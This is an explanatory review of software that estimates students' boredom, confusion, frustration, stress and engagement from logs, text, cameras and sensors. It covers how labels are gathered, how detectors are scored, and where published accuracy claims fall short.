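# Learning software that detects student stress, disengagement and overload: accuracy, privacy and effects on wellbeing

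## What do these systems try to detect, and how would anyone know they were right?

Affect detection in education is the use of software to estimate what students feel, and how hard they find their work, from data they produce while studying. Developers have built it into tutoring programs, classroom cameras, wristbands and chatbots. When the software estimates that a student is bored, frustrated, stressed or overloaded, it changes the lesson, sends a message or alerts an adult. People who argue about these products often treat three separate questions as one: whether software can detect a state, whether responding to it helps the student, and whether anyone should monitor students for it at all.

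A thirteen-year-old working through linear equations on a school laptop might type a wrong answer, ask for a hint, type another wrong answer eight seconds later, and then do nothing for a minute. The program records each action and its time. A detector, a trained model that estimates a student's state from recorded data, uses the errors, hints and pauses from the last few minutes to calculate, say, a 0.7 probability that she is confused. A rule in the program shows a worked example if that probability is above 0.6. The program then records her next answer, and the process repeats.

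That last step is a poor check on the inference. If her next answer is right, the example may have cleared up her confusion, or she may have been bored or talking to her neighbour and learned the method from the example. Her improvement is some evidence that the example was useful, but hardly any that she was confused.

*Emotional Learning Analytics*, by D'Mello and Jensen, describes a working version of this loop called Affective AutoTutor. It is an affect-aware tutor, a program that detects a student's affective state and responds to it. It teaches subjects such as physics through typed conversation, estimates boredom, confusion and frustration from the student's interactions, body movements and face, and replies with encouragement and a matching expression on an animated character. More recently, *MathBuddy* (2025) compared a mathematics tutor with its emotion detection switched on and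 off, and had students check the labels the software had assigned to 460 of their utterances. Asking students is an obvious way to check a label, but it is a weaker test when they see the software's answer first.

Other products use different data and send the results to different people. Classroom camera systems estimate attention from faces, posture and gaze, usually for a teacher's dashboard. Wearables measure signals such as heart rate and sweat, and a model uses them to estimate stress. Monitoring software on school accounts scans what students write and search for, and sends staff a distress alert, an automated notice that a student may be at risk of self-harm, suicide or violence. Wellbeing chatbots infer a student's mood from the conversation and respond directly to the student.

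### The states and why they matter

An affective state is a feeling that accompanies learning. D'Mello and Jensen prefer the term to "emotion", partly because psychologists still dispute whether confusion is an emotion. Five states dominate the research on learning, including boredom, confusion, frustration and anxiety. Students are bored when they find an activity dull, and confused when information does not fit what they already know. *The Confrustion Constellation* centres its definition of confusion on this "mismatch". Students are frustrated when something blocks a goal, and anxious when they expect that they may fail at something that matters to them.

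The *Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP) 2.0 Technical and Training Manual* defines the fifth state, engaged concentration, as focused attention on whatever the student is mainly doing, whether or not that is the assignment. A boy absorbed in a game under the desk is concentrating but off task, so observers who use the protocol record behaviour separately from feeling. Engagement is broader. It is a student's involvement in a task in what they do, think and feel, and disengagement is the absence of that involvement. A product that scores engagement by whether the student's eyes point at the screen covers, at best, part of what the student does.

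Stress and cognitive load come from different research traditions. Stress is the strain of facing a demand that seems threatening and beyond one's ability to cope. The psychologists Lazarus and Folkman, whose work Pekrun (2024) draws on in *Control-Value Theory*, described stress as depending on these two judgements, so two students facing the same exam can differ widely in stress. Cognitive load is the demand a task puts on working memory, which holds and manipulates a small amount of new information. Overload occurs when that demand exceeds working memory's capacity.

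Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s, explains why overload depends on the student as well as the task. A beginner solving 3(x − 2) = 12 has to keep in mind the bracket, the order of the steps and the aim of getting x alone. A student who has solved fifty such equations handles all of this as one familiar routine. Putting a diagram's labels on a different page also adds load, even though the mathematics stays the same. Overload and confusion can both lead to long pauses and wrong answers, but an overloaded student needs less to handle at once, while a confused student needs somebody to resolve the contradiction that confused them.

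For the feelings themselves, the most developed account is Pekrun's control-value theory. Achievement emotions, on this view, depend on two judgements: how much control the student feels over the activity or its outcome, and how much it matters to her. Pekrun treats the strength of anxiety as roughly a product,

anxiety ≈ expectation of failure × importance of failure,

so that a student who is sure of passing, or who does not care, feels little of it. The product breaks down at the top of the scale. Once failure seems certain, anxiety gives way to hopelessness, and a detector that took the student's new calm for improvement would have the matter backwards.

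Designing a response to boredom is even harder. Pekrun traces boredom to students seeing little value in the work, and it can arise both when the work is too easy and when it is too hard. Even if a program detected boredom perfectly, its designers would not know from that alone whether it should raise or lower the difficulty.

Pekrun also predicts how these emotions affect learning. Enjoyment should help under most conditions because it supports motivation and flexible thinking. Boredom and hopelessness should generally harm it. Anxiety has mixed effects, since worry takes up working memory and reduces interest in the subject, but fear of failing can make a student work harder.

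*Beyond cold technology* (Loderer, Pekrun and Lester, 2020) reviewed 186 studies of students' feelings when the teaching comes through a computer. It pooled the 149 that had appeared by May 2014, with 19,288 participants, and then compared 37 later ones with the result. The links between feelings and judgements were much as the theory predicts. Enjoyment correlated at 0.50 with perceived control and 0.56 with perceived value, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. The links between feelings and learning outcomes were much weaker.

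| State | Studies pooled | Average correlation with learning outcomes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 10 | 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| Anxiety | 29 | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.08 |
| Anger or frustration | 6 | −0.07 | −0.32 to 0.19 |
| Confusion | 7 | −0.09 | −0.44 to 0.28 |
| Boredom | 8 | −0.08 | −0.21 to 0.05 |

The figures for enjoyment and anxiety exclude statistical outliers. A correlation of −0.14 means that anxiety accounts for about 2% of the variation in outcomes, and the link may not be causal, since students who knew more beforehand were both less anxious and happier. The results for frustration, confusion and boredom, in the bottom three rows, should worry developers more, because many tutors try to detect these states. Each of these averages is based on six to eight studies, and none differs reliably from zero. The interval for confusion is wide enough to include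 both real harm and real benefit.

The timescales also differ, because most of the emotion measures in the 149 studies were questionnaires about what students habitually feel, whereas a detector estimates what one student feels in a particular minute. Nearly three quarters of the studies examined university students or other adults, not schoolchildren. Still, *Emotions in Mathematics Learning*, a review of 112 studies, found that anger, boredom and frustration all went with lower achievement in mathematics. Loderer and colleagues suggest one reason why they found such a small link between boredom and achievement: most of their studies used test scores, while course grades often include participation, and bored students participate less.

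Averages may be the wrong thing to look at. *How does Students' Affect in Virtual Learning Relate to Their Outcomes?* (Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 39 studies and found that engagement never had a negative relation to outcomes. Of the 20 studies that examined confusion, five found a positive relation to outcomes, two found a negative one, seven found none, and six had mixed results within the same study.

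Duration explains some of the disagreement. One team in the review counted confusion as resolved if at least two 20-second clips without confusion followed it, and as prolonged if it lasted for three clips or more. Resolved confusion went with more learning and prolonged confusion with less. Another team found that brief episodes of confusion and frustration, taken together, went with larger gains in mathematics. Setting seems to matter too, since seven of the eight studies with a negative result for confusion took place in classrooms, not laboratories. In a half-hour laboratory task, the confusion may clear up quickly or do little harm. A program that steps in at the first sign of confusion could interrupt confusion that is useful for learning.

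These states can also occur together. In *On the dynamics of affective states during play* (2025), a study of people playing a game, players reported frustration 144 times, and 63 of those times they reported confusion too. Many detectors give each state a separate yes or no, and many sets of labels allow only one state at a time. A single label for a player who is both confused and frustrated omits one of those states, so the error exists before any software is involved.

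### Where the labels come from

D'Mello and Jensen argue that affective states such as boredom are conceptual entities, which researchers can infer but not measure directly. Developers therefore need labels, which are human judgements or self-reports of a student's state, to train and test every detector. Researchers get these labels in three main ways.

The simplest method is for the software to ask students how they feel and have them pick a word. This scales well. One project on an online algebra platform collected 133,966 reports from 69,174 students, about two each. Asking much more often starts to disrupt the learning that the reports are supposed to describe. Ocumpaugh and colleagues add that young children do not yet sort emotions into adult categories, that older students may give the answer that makes them look good, and that naming an emotion can change the body's response to it,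 which is a particular problem when training a model on heart rate.

The wording and timing of the question also affect the answers. *A Methodological Framework for Capturing Cognitive-Affective States in Collaborative Learning* (2025) compared states that participants volunteered with states they gave when prompted. The two sets of reports were broadly similar, but participants reported "confused" more often unprompted and low-energy states more often when prompted. The menu had no option for neutral engagement, and participants seem to have chosen "curious" and "optimistic" instead. A detector trained on those reports would label neutrally engaged students "curious".

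The second way is to have certified observers code students' affect and behaviour in class, using a protocol called BROMP. They watch students one at a time in a fixed order, so that the liveliest students do not get all the attention. According to the University of Pennsylvania, where one of the protocol's developers works, observers have up to 20 seconds for each student and record only the first behaviour and the first affective state they see. They use any available evidence, including the student's on-screen work, remarks, posture, facial expression and interactions with neighbours. Researchers then match each code to the software's log for the same moment.

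Single cues can be misleading, because students who are concentrating often scowl and American students often smile when frustrated. Ocumpaugh and colleagues report that observers agree with one another less when they rely on specific cues than when they judge the whole scene, which may be a problem for detectors based on faces alone.

The third way is to record video and code it afterwards. A trained coder can pause and replay the video, though the camera may miss events elsewhere in the room. In another version, students watch a replay of their own face and screen and say what they were feeling. This was the most common method in the review by Karumbaiah and colleagues, used in 18 of the 39 studies, and it mostly produced null results for confusion and frustration. One possible reason is that students may not remember a passing frustration half an hour later. Another is that these studies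 had far less data than those that used automated detectors.

Ocumpaugh and colleagues say that a gold standard is impossible to obtain, even though they have every reason to favour their own method. The student, a classmate, the teacher and a certified observer might each name a different state for the same moment, and it is not clear that any of them would be more right than the others. Sensors do not solve this problem, because developers train sensor-based detectors on the same self-reports, observations and video codes. When a company says that its detector is accurate, it can only mean that the output matches a label someone assigned.

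A different check is whether a detector's output predicts something else that matters. D'Mello and Jensen describe detectors for ASSISTments, a mathematics tutor for middle and high schools. For 1,393 other students, the detectors' output had absolute correlations of between 0.09 and 0.45 with state test scores. In a further study, the output helped to predict which of 3,707 students later enrolled in college. The detectors clearly pick up something that matters, but it is less certain that they pick up boredom. The same logs record errors and requests for hints, and students who struggle with mathematics in the tutor will tend to struggle with it in the test, whether or not they are bored.

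### Scoring the match

The first number to ask for describes the labels and not the detector. If two observers cannot agree on who is bored, there is little for a model to match. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who both say "not bored" nearly every time will agree nearly every time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two observers code the same 100 moments, each codes 20 of them as "bored", and they agree on 86. By chance alone, they would both say "bored" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and "not bored" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.56. BROMP certification requires 0.6, so the pair would fail despite agreeing 86% of the time.

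Ocumpaugh and colleagues admit that any such cut-off is arbitrary, and that a given kappa is harder to reach in some data than in others. Their procedure also excludes an observation from the kappa for affect if either observer enters a question mark for the student's affective state. The certified kappa therefore measures agreement only on moments that both observers felt able to judge, while a detector in a classroom also receives data from the other moments.

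Most detectors output a probability, and a common way to score them is AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If a detector gives two bored moments scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three other moments 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one bored and one other moment. The bored moment scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5. The ASSISTments detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.68 for the four affective states on A′, a closely related measure, so they ordered roughly two pairs in three correctly. They did better on behaviour, which is easier to identify than feeling, for human observers as well. They scored 0.80 to 0.82 for off-task behaviour and for "gaming the system", where a student exploits hints and feedback to get through without learning.

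A product needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and AUC doesn't determine where to set it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 moments are labeled as frustrated, and the detector raises 150 alarms, of which 60 are correct. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 60/150, or 40%. Its recall, the share of frustrated moments that it catches, is 60/100, or 60%. Lowering the threshold will usually catch more of the frustrated moments but also raise more false alarms. For a rare state, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the AUC is fairly high.

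Whether 40% precision is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. D'Mello and Jensen recommend "fail-soft" responses, which do a student no harm if the inference is wrong. An optional hint probably meets that standard, but a call to a child's parents about suicide does not. In the suicide case, the 40% of cases that the detector missed would also be a serious concern.

All of these scores can mislead if the model is tested on students whose data it was trained on. Suppose Ana types slowly and was bored in 45 of 50 observations, while Ben types faster and was bored in 5 of 50. A model that has learned only "slow typists are bored" will be right about 90% of the time on new observations of Ana and Ben. But it will be right only 10% of the time on Carla, who also types slowly but was bored in 5 of 50 observations. Student-level validation guards against this by testing a detector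 only on students whose data was not used to train it. The ASSISTments researchers had data from 229 students and put all of each student's data in either the training set or the test set. Their scores are therefore a fair guide to how the detectors would perform on new students from the same population, but not on students from a different one.

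## How does software infer a student's state from clicks, answers and text?

A log-based detector uses only the software's timestamped record of a student's clicks, answers and hint requests. To build one, researchers first have observers label short stretches of a lesson with the student's apparent state. A program then summarises the actions in each stretch as a set of numbers, and an algorithm searches for combinations of those numbers that go with each label. Finally, the researchers test the model on students left out of the training data.

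### A frustration detector for a combat-medic game

DeFalco, Rowe and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting and Addressing Frustration in a Serious Game for Military Training*, studied TC3Sim, a game in which US Army trainees practise treating wounded soldiers under fire. In September 2013, 119 cadets at West Point played it for about 20 minutes each. They treated a soldier who had lost a leg, worked in a village under attack, and finally treated a soldier with several haemorrhages who died whatever they did.

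Two observers coded the cadets' feelings and behaviour with BROMP. They made 3,066 observations over the whole session, but only 755 were made during the game, about six per cadet. The cadet was concentrating in 435 of the 755, confused in 174, bored in 73 and frustrated in 32, so the frustration detector had few examples of frustration to learn from.

A program then summarised the matching 20 seconds of log as 39 features. Some described the player, such as whether he was under fire or had left his unit. Others described the patient's bleeding, heart rate and blood pressure, or counted actions such as applying a tourniquet. Still others measured time, such as the seconds since the player's last action.

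The researchers trained a separate yes-or-no detector for each state. When cadets are not frustrated 96% of the time, an algorithm can score well by always answering "no", so the researchers duplicated the rare cases in the training data to make the two classes more even. They split the cadets at random into ten groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been tested. They also chose the features again each time, because choosing them once from everybody's data would have let the test cadets' data influence the model and inflate its scores.

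The frustration model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability:

score = constant
+ 1.08 × summed change in the patient's systolic blood pressure
+ 1.04 × the patient's highest heart rate
+ 0.131 × number of times the player was out of cover
+ 0.013 × number of times the player was safe from ongoing enemy fire
− 0.07 × number of "blood sweeps" (checks of the patient's body for bleeding)

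probability of frustration = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The model uses the simulated patient's blood pressure and heart rate, and no data from the cadet's body. The cadets wore bracelets that measured skin conductance, but many recordings stopped early, and the researchers left those data out.

The sizes of the weights are comparable only if the features share a scale, so the signs are safer to interpret. The estimated probability of frustration rises when the patient is deteriorating and the player is exposed, and falls when the player is examining the patient. These features describe the player's situation more than the player's reaction to it. Two cadets who take the same actions while their patients bleed to death in the same way get the same score, even if one is furious and the other is amused. Since the last scenario always ended in a death, the model may also have partly learned to detect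 that scenario.

DeFalco and colleagues built a second set of detectors from the cadets' posture in the same sessions and tested them in the same way. The table gives the best result for each state.

| State | Share of observations | Log-based kappa | Log-based A′ | Posture kappa | Posture A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 9.7% | 0.469 | 0.848 | 0.109 | 0.528 |
| Engaged concentration | 57.6% | 0.156 | 0.590 | 0.087 | 0.532 |
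| Frustration | 4.2% | 0.105 | 0.692 | 0.061 | 0.518 |
| Surprise | 3.8% | 0.081 | 0.698 | −0.001 | 0.493 |
| Confusion | 23.1% | 0.056 | 0.552 | 0.062 | 0.535 |

The log-based boredom detector is good by the standards of the field, but the confusion detector is hardly better than guessing. Observers recorded confusion more than twice as often as boredom, so a shortage of examples can't explain the difference. The researchers could not tell whether the 39 features failed to capture the signs of confusion or confused cadets did not behave alike.

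The frustration detector has a respectable A′ but a very low kappa, which is possible because frustration is rare. Suppose a detector caught 16 of the 32 frustrated moments and wrongly flagged a fifth of the other 723, or 145 moments. Its kappa would be about 0.10, close to the real figure, and only 16 of its 161 alarms (10%) would be correct. Such a detector could still be useful for comparing large groups of students, but it would be a poor basis for telling a particular cadet that he seems frustrated.

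Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried six algorithms for each log-based detector and reported the best. For frustration, the other five gave kappas between −0.010 and 0.099.

Boredom, the state the software detected best, correlated with slightly more learning in these sessions (0.20). Frustration correlated with less learning (−0.17), though this result was not statistically significant. The researchers therefore chose to act on frustration, and in later experiments they used the frustration detector, which was much weaker than the one for boredom, to trigger encouraging messages.

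### Why posture did worse

To measure posture, a Microsoft Kinect depth camera on a tripod in front of each cadet recorded the position of the head and shoulders ten to twelve times a second. A program turned these positions into 73 features, such as how much the cadet had moved or leaned forward in the last 5, 10 or 20 seconds. Sometimes the camera tracked an observer walking behind the cadet instead, so the researchers filtered those moments out.

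Earlier studies had found that posture gave information about feelings, but many of them tested one person at a time in a laboratory. In this study, up to ten cadets sat at stations whose cameras may have been at slightly different angles. Both observers also said that the cadets showed their feelings less openly than the schoolchildren and civilian students they usually coded. This reserve can't fully explain the difference, because the observers still reached the level of agreement that BROMP requires.

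The comparison may also favour the logs over the posture data. Observers are more likely to judge a cadet frustrated if they can see on the screen that his patient is dying, and only the logs record this.

One practical advantage of posture features is that developers can reuse them with other software. They have to design most log features afresh for each program, because a count of blood sweeps, for example, is useless in an algebra tutor. This problem is separate from whether a finished detector works in another school.

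### The same method in mathematics lessons

The detectors for ASSISTments, the mathematics tutor, were based on more data. San Pedro, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of Affect and Knowledge from Student Interaction*, report that two observers made 3,075 observations of 229 students. The observers agreed with a kappa of 0.72 on the 51 observations they made together. The detectors had much lower kappas of 0.358 for engaged concentration, 0.301 for frustration and 0.229 for boredom.

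Frustration was about as rare as in TC3Sim, at 4.4% of observations. A′ was also almost the same, at 0.681, but kappa was nearly three times as high. The larger sample probably helped, since it contained about 135 observations of frustration instead of 32.

San Pedro and colleagues also found that the detectors' average probability for a state was systematically higher or lower than the share of observations in which the state occurred, so they rescaled the outputs to match. Without such a correction, an output of 0.7 for frustration does not mean that seven in ten students with that score are frustrated, and a threshold of 0.6 for intervening has no clear meaning. Rescaling corrected the average but does not guarantee that each individual probability is right.

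They then ran the detectors on five years of logs from 8,454 students, too many for observers to cover. Estimated boredom was slightly more common on material that students knew poorly, and estimated frustration was more common on both very hard and very easy material. This differs from a popular theory that students are bored when work is too easy and frustrated when it is too hard. The researchers suggest that some bored students have given up, and that some frustrated students want harder problems and can't get them. However, a second model estimated what each student knew from right and wrong answers in the same logs. If the boredom detector also relied on wrong answers, its estimates would be somewhat correlated with the knowledge estimates regardless of how students felt.

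### Pauses, guessing and smiley faces

Much of any log consists of gaps in which the student does nothing. Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2026), in *Emotions in Action*, studied these gaps in *Crystal Island*, a game in which 122 middle-school students investigated a disease outbreak. Log-based detectors, trained on students' own reports, estimated each student's state every 20 seconds. Inside buildings, where the scientific work takes place, students were inactive 0.67 times per 20-second window of estimated confusion and 0.29 times per window of estimated boredom. Outdoors, the rates were 0.20 for confusion and 0.62 for boredom.

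A pause may therefore mean that a student is thinking if it happens in the laboratory, or has lost interest if it happens on the beach. But some of this pattern may come from the detectors. They infer boredom from actions, so if they learned to associate wandering outdoors with boredom, they will label students who wander outdoors as bored.

Detectors of disengaged behaviour avoid some of this difficulty because they classify behaviour rather than feelings. Off-task behaviour means leaving the task, for instance to chat about the weekend. The software records only a gap in activity, and a student who is asking the teacher about the problem produces the same gap. *Detecting Students' Off-Task Behavior in Intelligent Tutoring Systems with Machine Learning Techniques* describes a model that uses the student's performance and mouse movements as well as the timing of actions. The model also has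 a version fitted to each student, since a pause that is normal for one may be unusual for another. That seems sensible, but the personal version can't help with a new student until it has data from them.

Gaming the system, such as clicking through hints until the answer appears, leaves much clearer traces. Rapid guessing, for example, is part of gaming itself but at most a symptom of boredom. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two coders read clips of eight consecutive actions from a chemistry tutor's logs and judged whether each contained gaming, reaching a kappa of 0.86. Their job was easier than that of BROMP observers because they were judging the log itself, so a detector that uses logs has access to nearly everything they saw.

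It is less clear what can be inferred about a student from gaming. The ten participants, nine of them undergraduates, had to think aloud as they worked. In the 39 of 117 clips that showed gaming, they often spoke at greater length than in the others, and they were more likely to process information and notice errors but less likely to plan. The sample was tiny, and the participants were adults who knew that a researcher was listening, but the result counts against treating gaming as plain laziness. The same paper cites earlier work in which features of the software, such as abstract hints and badly designed toolbars, accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as students' traits did. Students may therefore appear on a teacher's list of those who game the system because the problems they were given are badly designed.

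A newer kind of detector needs no training on labelled examples. In *Multimodal LLM-based approach for detecting Disengagement from Task Goal (DTG)*, Nasiar, Baker and colleagues used a general model that accepts video and text to find students who used a mathematics program for something else, such as drawing smiley faces on its whiteboard. These students are still using the software, so they are not off task in the usual sense. The researchers replayed the logged pen strokes of 180 students as videos, cut each into ten-second clips, and gave the model three frames from each clip with written instructions. A whole video was flagged if the model found signs of disengagement in at least one clip.

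When the prompt gave only a one-sentence definition of the behaviour, the model's kappa against human coders was 0.40. Adding step-by-step rules and an instruction to act as an expert coder raised kappa to 0.71, with 77.6% precision and 76.4% recall. Replacing the word "analyze" with "examine" in that prompt lowered kappa to 0.65. Developers no longer need thousands of labels to train such a detector, but they still need labels to test which prompt wording works better.

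### Inferring feelings from what students write

When students talk to a chatbot tutor, a large language model can infer their state from their words, with no training on the course or the students. *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues* (Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal, 2025) applies this method to PyTutor, a programming tutor based on GPT-4o that gives hints and asks questions but withholds full solutions. The data cover 261 undergraduates at three US institutions over two semesters. The 16,986 turns include the tutor's, so the percentages for students are based on about 8,540 turns.

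Three models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received each turn with the same instructions. Each returned up to five emotion labels in order of likelihood, with ratings from 1 to 9 for how pleasant the feeling was, how energised the student seemed and how much the turn helped learning. The researchers weighted the ratings by the rank of the label (1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three labels), then averaged them across the models. They chose the emotion that the most models had named and broke ties in favour of the more pleasant one, which biases the results towards positive emotions.

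This method labelled 45.8% of student turns as neutral, 22.2% as confused, 15.8% as curious and 8.6% as frustrated. It labelled only 0.4% as anxious. The researchers describe the students' mood as mildly positive, although the median pleasantness rating was 5, the midpoint of the scale.

Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal also sorted the student turns into thirds by pleasantness. After a turn in the lowest third, the student's next turn was in the lowest third again 49% of the time and in the highest 29%. They take this as a sign that negative feelings often resolve quickly, but labelling errors would produce the same pattern. If the models mislabel a blunt "it doesn't work" as distress and label the next message correctly, the student appears to have recovered within one turn.

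According to the abstract, students "typically report" mildly positive feelings, but nobody asked the students how they felt. No human coder checked the labels either, which the researchers name as their most important limitation. All three models are now well behind the best available. A current model might interpret the messages better, but human coders would still need to check its labels.

Pooling several models does not replace that check, because models can share a mistake. The choice of model can also change the result. In *CLiVR* (2025), seven models labelled 427 utterances from trainees practising conversations with AI-simulated patients in virtual reality. Three closely related models agreed almost perfectly with each other but only moderately with the large language models. One of the three labelled about 18 utterances (4.2%) negative, while GPT-4o mini labelled only one (0.2%)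 negative. The trainees did not report how they felt, so there is no way to tell which count was more accurate.

Human coders would only partly check the model's accuracy, because they would read the same text and look for the same signs of confusion. If a lost student types "ok, thanks", the coders and the model will probably both miss the confusion.

Research outside education suggests that this gap between text and feeling is real. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels with the emotions that writers reported for their own texts. Human annotators and language models both had significant limitations, but the models did better in nearly every comparison. Human coders may therefore be less accurate than the software they are supposed to check. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), three expert coders chose between the emotion a writer had disclosed and the one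 a model had predicted. They preferred the model's answer 43.7% of the time and the writer's own 40.0%. An expert's approval shows that a label is plausible, but the writer may not have felt that emotion.

The obvious way to test a model is to compare its labels with students' own reports. In *MathBuddy*, students saw the software's labels before judging them. *Detecting Self-Reported Cognitive-Affective States in Collaborative Problem Solving* (Venkatesha, Anindho and Blanchard, 2026) avoided this by collecting the reports separately. In that study, 27 adults worked in groups of three to find the weights of some blocks. Each participant then watched a recording of the session and marked moments of confusion, frustration or five other states. The researchers trained models on tone of voice and on numerical summaries of the words spoken, then tested them on groups left out of the training.

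Four states were detectable above chance, with AUCs of 0.618 for disengagement, 0.607 for optimism, 0.600 for curiosity and 0.570 for confusion. Frustration scored 0.634, but with only 16 examples the result could have been luck. These are the best scores from several combinations of words, voice and length of recording, so they are probably too high. In one moment that a participant had marked as frustrating, the group had just guessed a weight wrongly. The speaker noted the error and gave the right number in words that expressed no frustration.

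Venkatesha and colleagues did not use a large language model to assign the labels, and a strong one might do better if given the whole conversation. Of these results, theirs is still the closest to the missing test for tutoring chats. Their AUC was near 0.6, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

Stress is even harder to infer, because it depends on what a student thinks is at stake. In *Decoding Student Minds*, Ben Chaabene, Hammami and Kahloul (2025) built a chatbot that infers stress, engagement and understanding from text and optional speech. Over eight weeks, 45 students in a programming course each used it 16 times. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separately test the model on unseen students, and that sessions from the same student could appear in both the training and test data. The model may therefore have scored well partly by recognising individual students.

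Software could also combine evidence from logs and text. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) says that older tutors mostly stored their detectors' output for research and seldom used it to change a lesson. It proposes including that output in the language model's instructions, because the detectors were trained on classroom observations that were not available for training language models. A chatbot could then take into account that a student who typed "ok, thanks" had asked for five hints in the previous minute. The chatbot would also repeat the detector's false alarms, and a confident message about a student's frustration would not show that the estimate behind it was weak.

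## How do cameras and body sensors estimate attention, stress and mental overload?

Cameras and heart monitors keep recording when a student stares at an equation for two minutes, while the software's log shows only a gap. Developers build sensor-based detectors in much the same way as log-based ones. The main new difficulty is that many things outside the lesson also affect the measurements. A student's heart may be racing because of the equation or because she has just run up the stairs.

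Researchers mostly use cameras to estimate attention and engagement, and wearables to estimate stress. They estimate cognitive load with eye trackers and EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

### Attention and engagement from video

When a webcam films a student watching a recorded lecture, a program might take ten seconds of the video, select some of the frames and find the face in each. Older systems then measure predefined features, including head pose (the angles at which the head is turned and tilted), gaze direction and action units (movements of particular facial muscles, such as those that lower the brow). Newer systems usually use a neural network that learns its own features and converts each image into a long list of numbers. These learned features often predict the labels better, but most of them are hard to interpret.

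A second model then processes the frames in order, because a blink and a student falling asleep can look the same in a single image. It outputs an engagement level, often one of four from "very low" to "very high".

*ViBED-Net* (Gothwal, Banaerjee and Biswas, 2025) describes a recent system of this kind. The system takes 60 frames from each ten-second clip and processes them in two streams, one using the whole frame, including posture and background, and the other using only the face. In each stream, one network converts every frame into 1,028 numbers, and a second, called an LSTM, processes the frames in order and updates a running summary. A final network combines the two summaries and chooses a level.

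When the program can't find a face, the student may have turned away to talk to a friend, but many systems treat the missing face only as a technical fault. *PriorNet* (Vedernikov, 2026) keeps a blank image in place of each missing face, so that the model can learn whether missing faces go with low engagement. On two collections of clips, this change alone raised accuracy by about two percentage points. But a face can also go missing because the room is dark or the student is bending over to take notes. A model trained mainly on inattentive students who looked away may misjudge a diligent student who looks down to write.

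### The DAiSEE dataset and current scores

Most of these systems are tested on clips from the same dataset, *DAiSEE*. Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues (2016) filmed 112 students in places such as dorm rooms, a library and crowded labs while they watched two videos, one educational and one recreational, lasting 20 minutes in total. The students were aged 18 to 30, all were Asian, and 80 were men. The researchers cut the recordings into ten-second clips and kept 9,068 of them.

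People hired online labelled the clips, with ten rating each one for engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration on a four-level scale with no neutral option. Psychologists separately rated 1,157 clips, and the researchers discarded the work of any online rater who agreed too little with the psychologists. An algorithm then combined the remaining ratings, giving more weight to raters who seemed more reliable. The students did not report how they felt.

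| State | Very low | Low | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 61 | 459 | 4,477 | 4,071 |
| Boredom | 3,869 | 2,931 | 1,934 | 334 |
| Confusion | 6,024 | 2,191 | 752 | 101 |
| Frustration | 6,986 | 1,649 | 346 | 87 |

The states a teacher would most want to know about are rare. Only 520 clips, about 6%, show low or very low engagement. A program that rated every clip "very low" for frustration would be right for 77% of them, while the best overall model that Gupta and colleagues tried in 2016 scored 73.5%.

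For engagement, that model scored 57.9%. ViBED-Net now scores 73.43%, and PriorNet 69.06%. *Class-attention Video Transformer for Engagement Intensity Prediction* (2022) divides the 1,784 clips in the standard test set into 4 with very low engagement, 84 with low, 882 with high and 814 with very high. A model that always answered "high" would therefore score 49%.

ViBED-Net found one of the four "very low" clips and 79% of the "low" ones, with a precision of 80% on the "low" clips. The result for "low" clips would be useful if it held up, but a version that used a transformer instead of the LSTM found only 13% of them. Gothwal and colleagues report a single result for each version, and the whole test set comes from only 21 students, so a few easily recognised faces could make a large difference to the score for the 84 "low" clips.

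Further gains in scores on DAiSEE may come only from imitating its raters more closely. Gupta and colleagues' final labels matched the psychologists' labels for 70% of the clips that both had rated, and ViBED-Net agrees with the final labels about as often. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of clips.

Vedernikov also tested PriorNet on three other datasets. Two of the results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. These scores give more weight to more common classes.

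| Dataset | People | Who supplied the labels | PriorNet's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAiSEE | 112 | Online raters, screened against psychologists | 69.06% accuracy |
| EngageNet | 127 | Three experts per clip | 73.58% accuracy |
| DREAMS | 32 | The people filmed, every 40 seconds | 0.515 weighted F1 |
| PAFE | 15 | The people filmed, every 40 seconds | 0.780 weighted F1 |

The rows can't be ranked because the datasets define their classes differently. The EngageNet figure comes from validation clips, which developers can use to adjust their models, so it may be somewhat too high. The DREAMS and PAFE results are more interesting because they test the model against people's own reports. In PAFE, viewers reported only whether they were focused, and the model predicts this fairly well. On DREAMS, it beat the previous best of 0.434 but still made many mistakes.

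Giving raters clearer rules can also improve labels. *CMOSE* (2023), a dataset of online classes with many more disengaged clips than DAiSEE, gave seven raters a list of behaviours, such as looking down, and the engagement score that each indicated. The raters' scores agreed closely, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But raters who follow the same list will agree even when the list is wrong, for example about a student who looks down to write.

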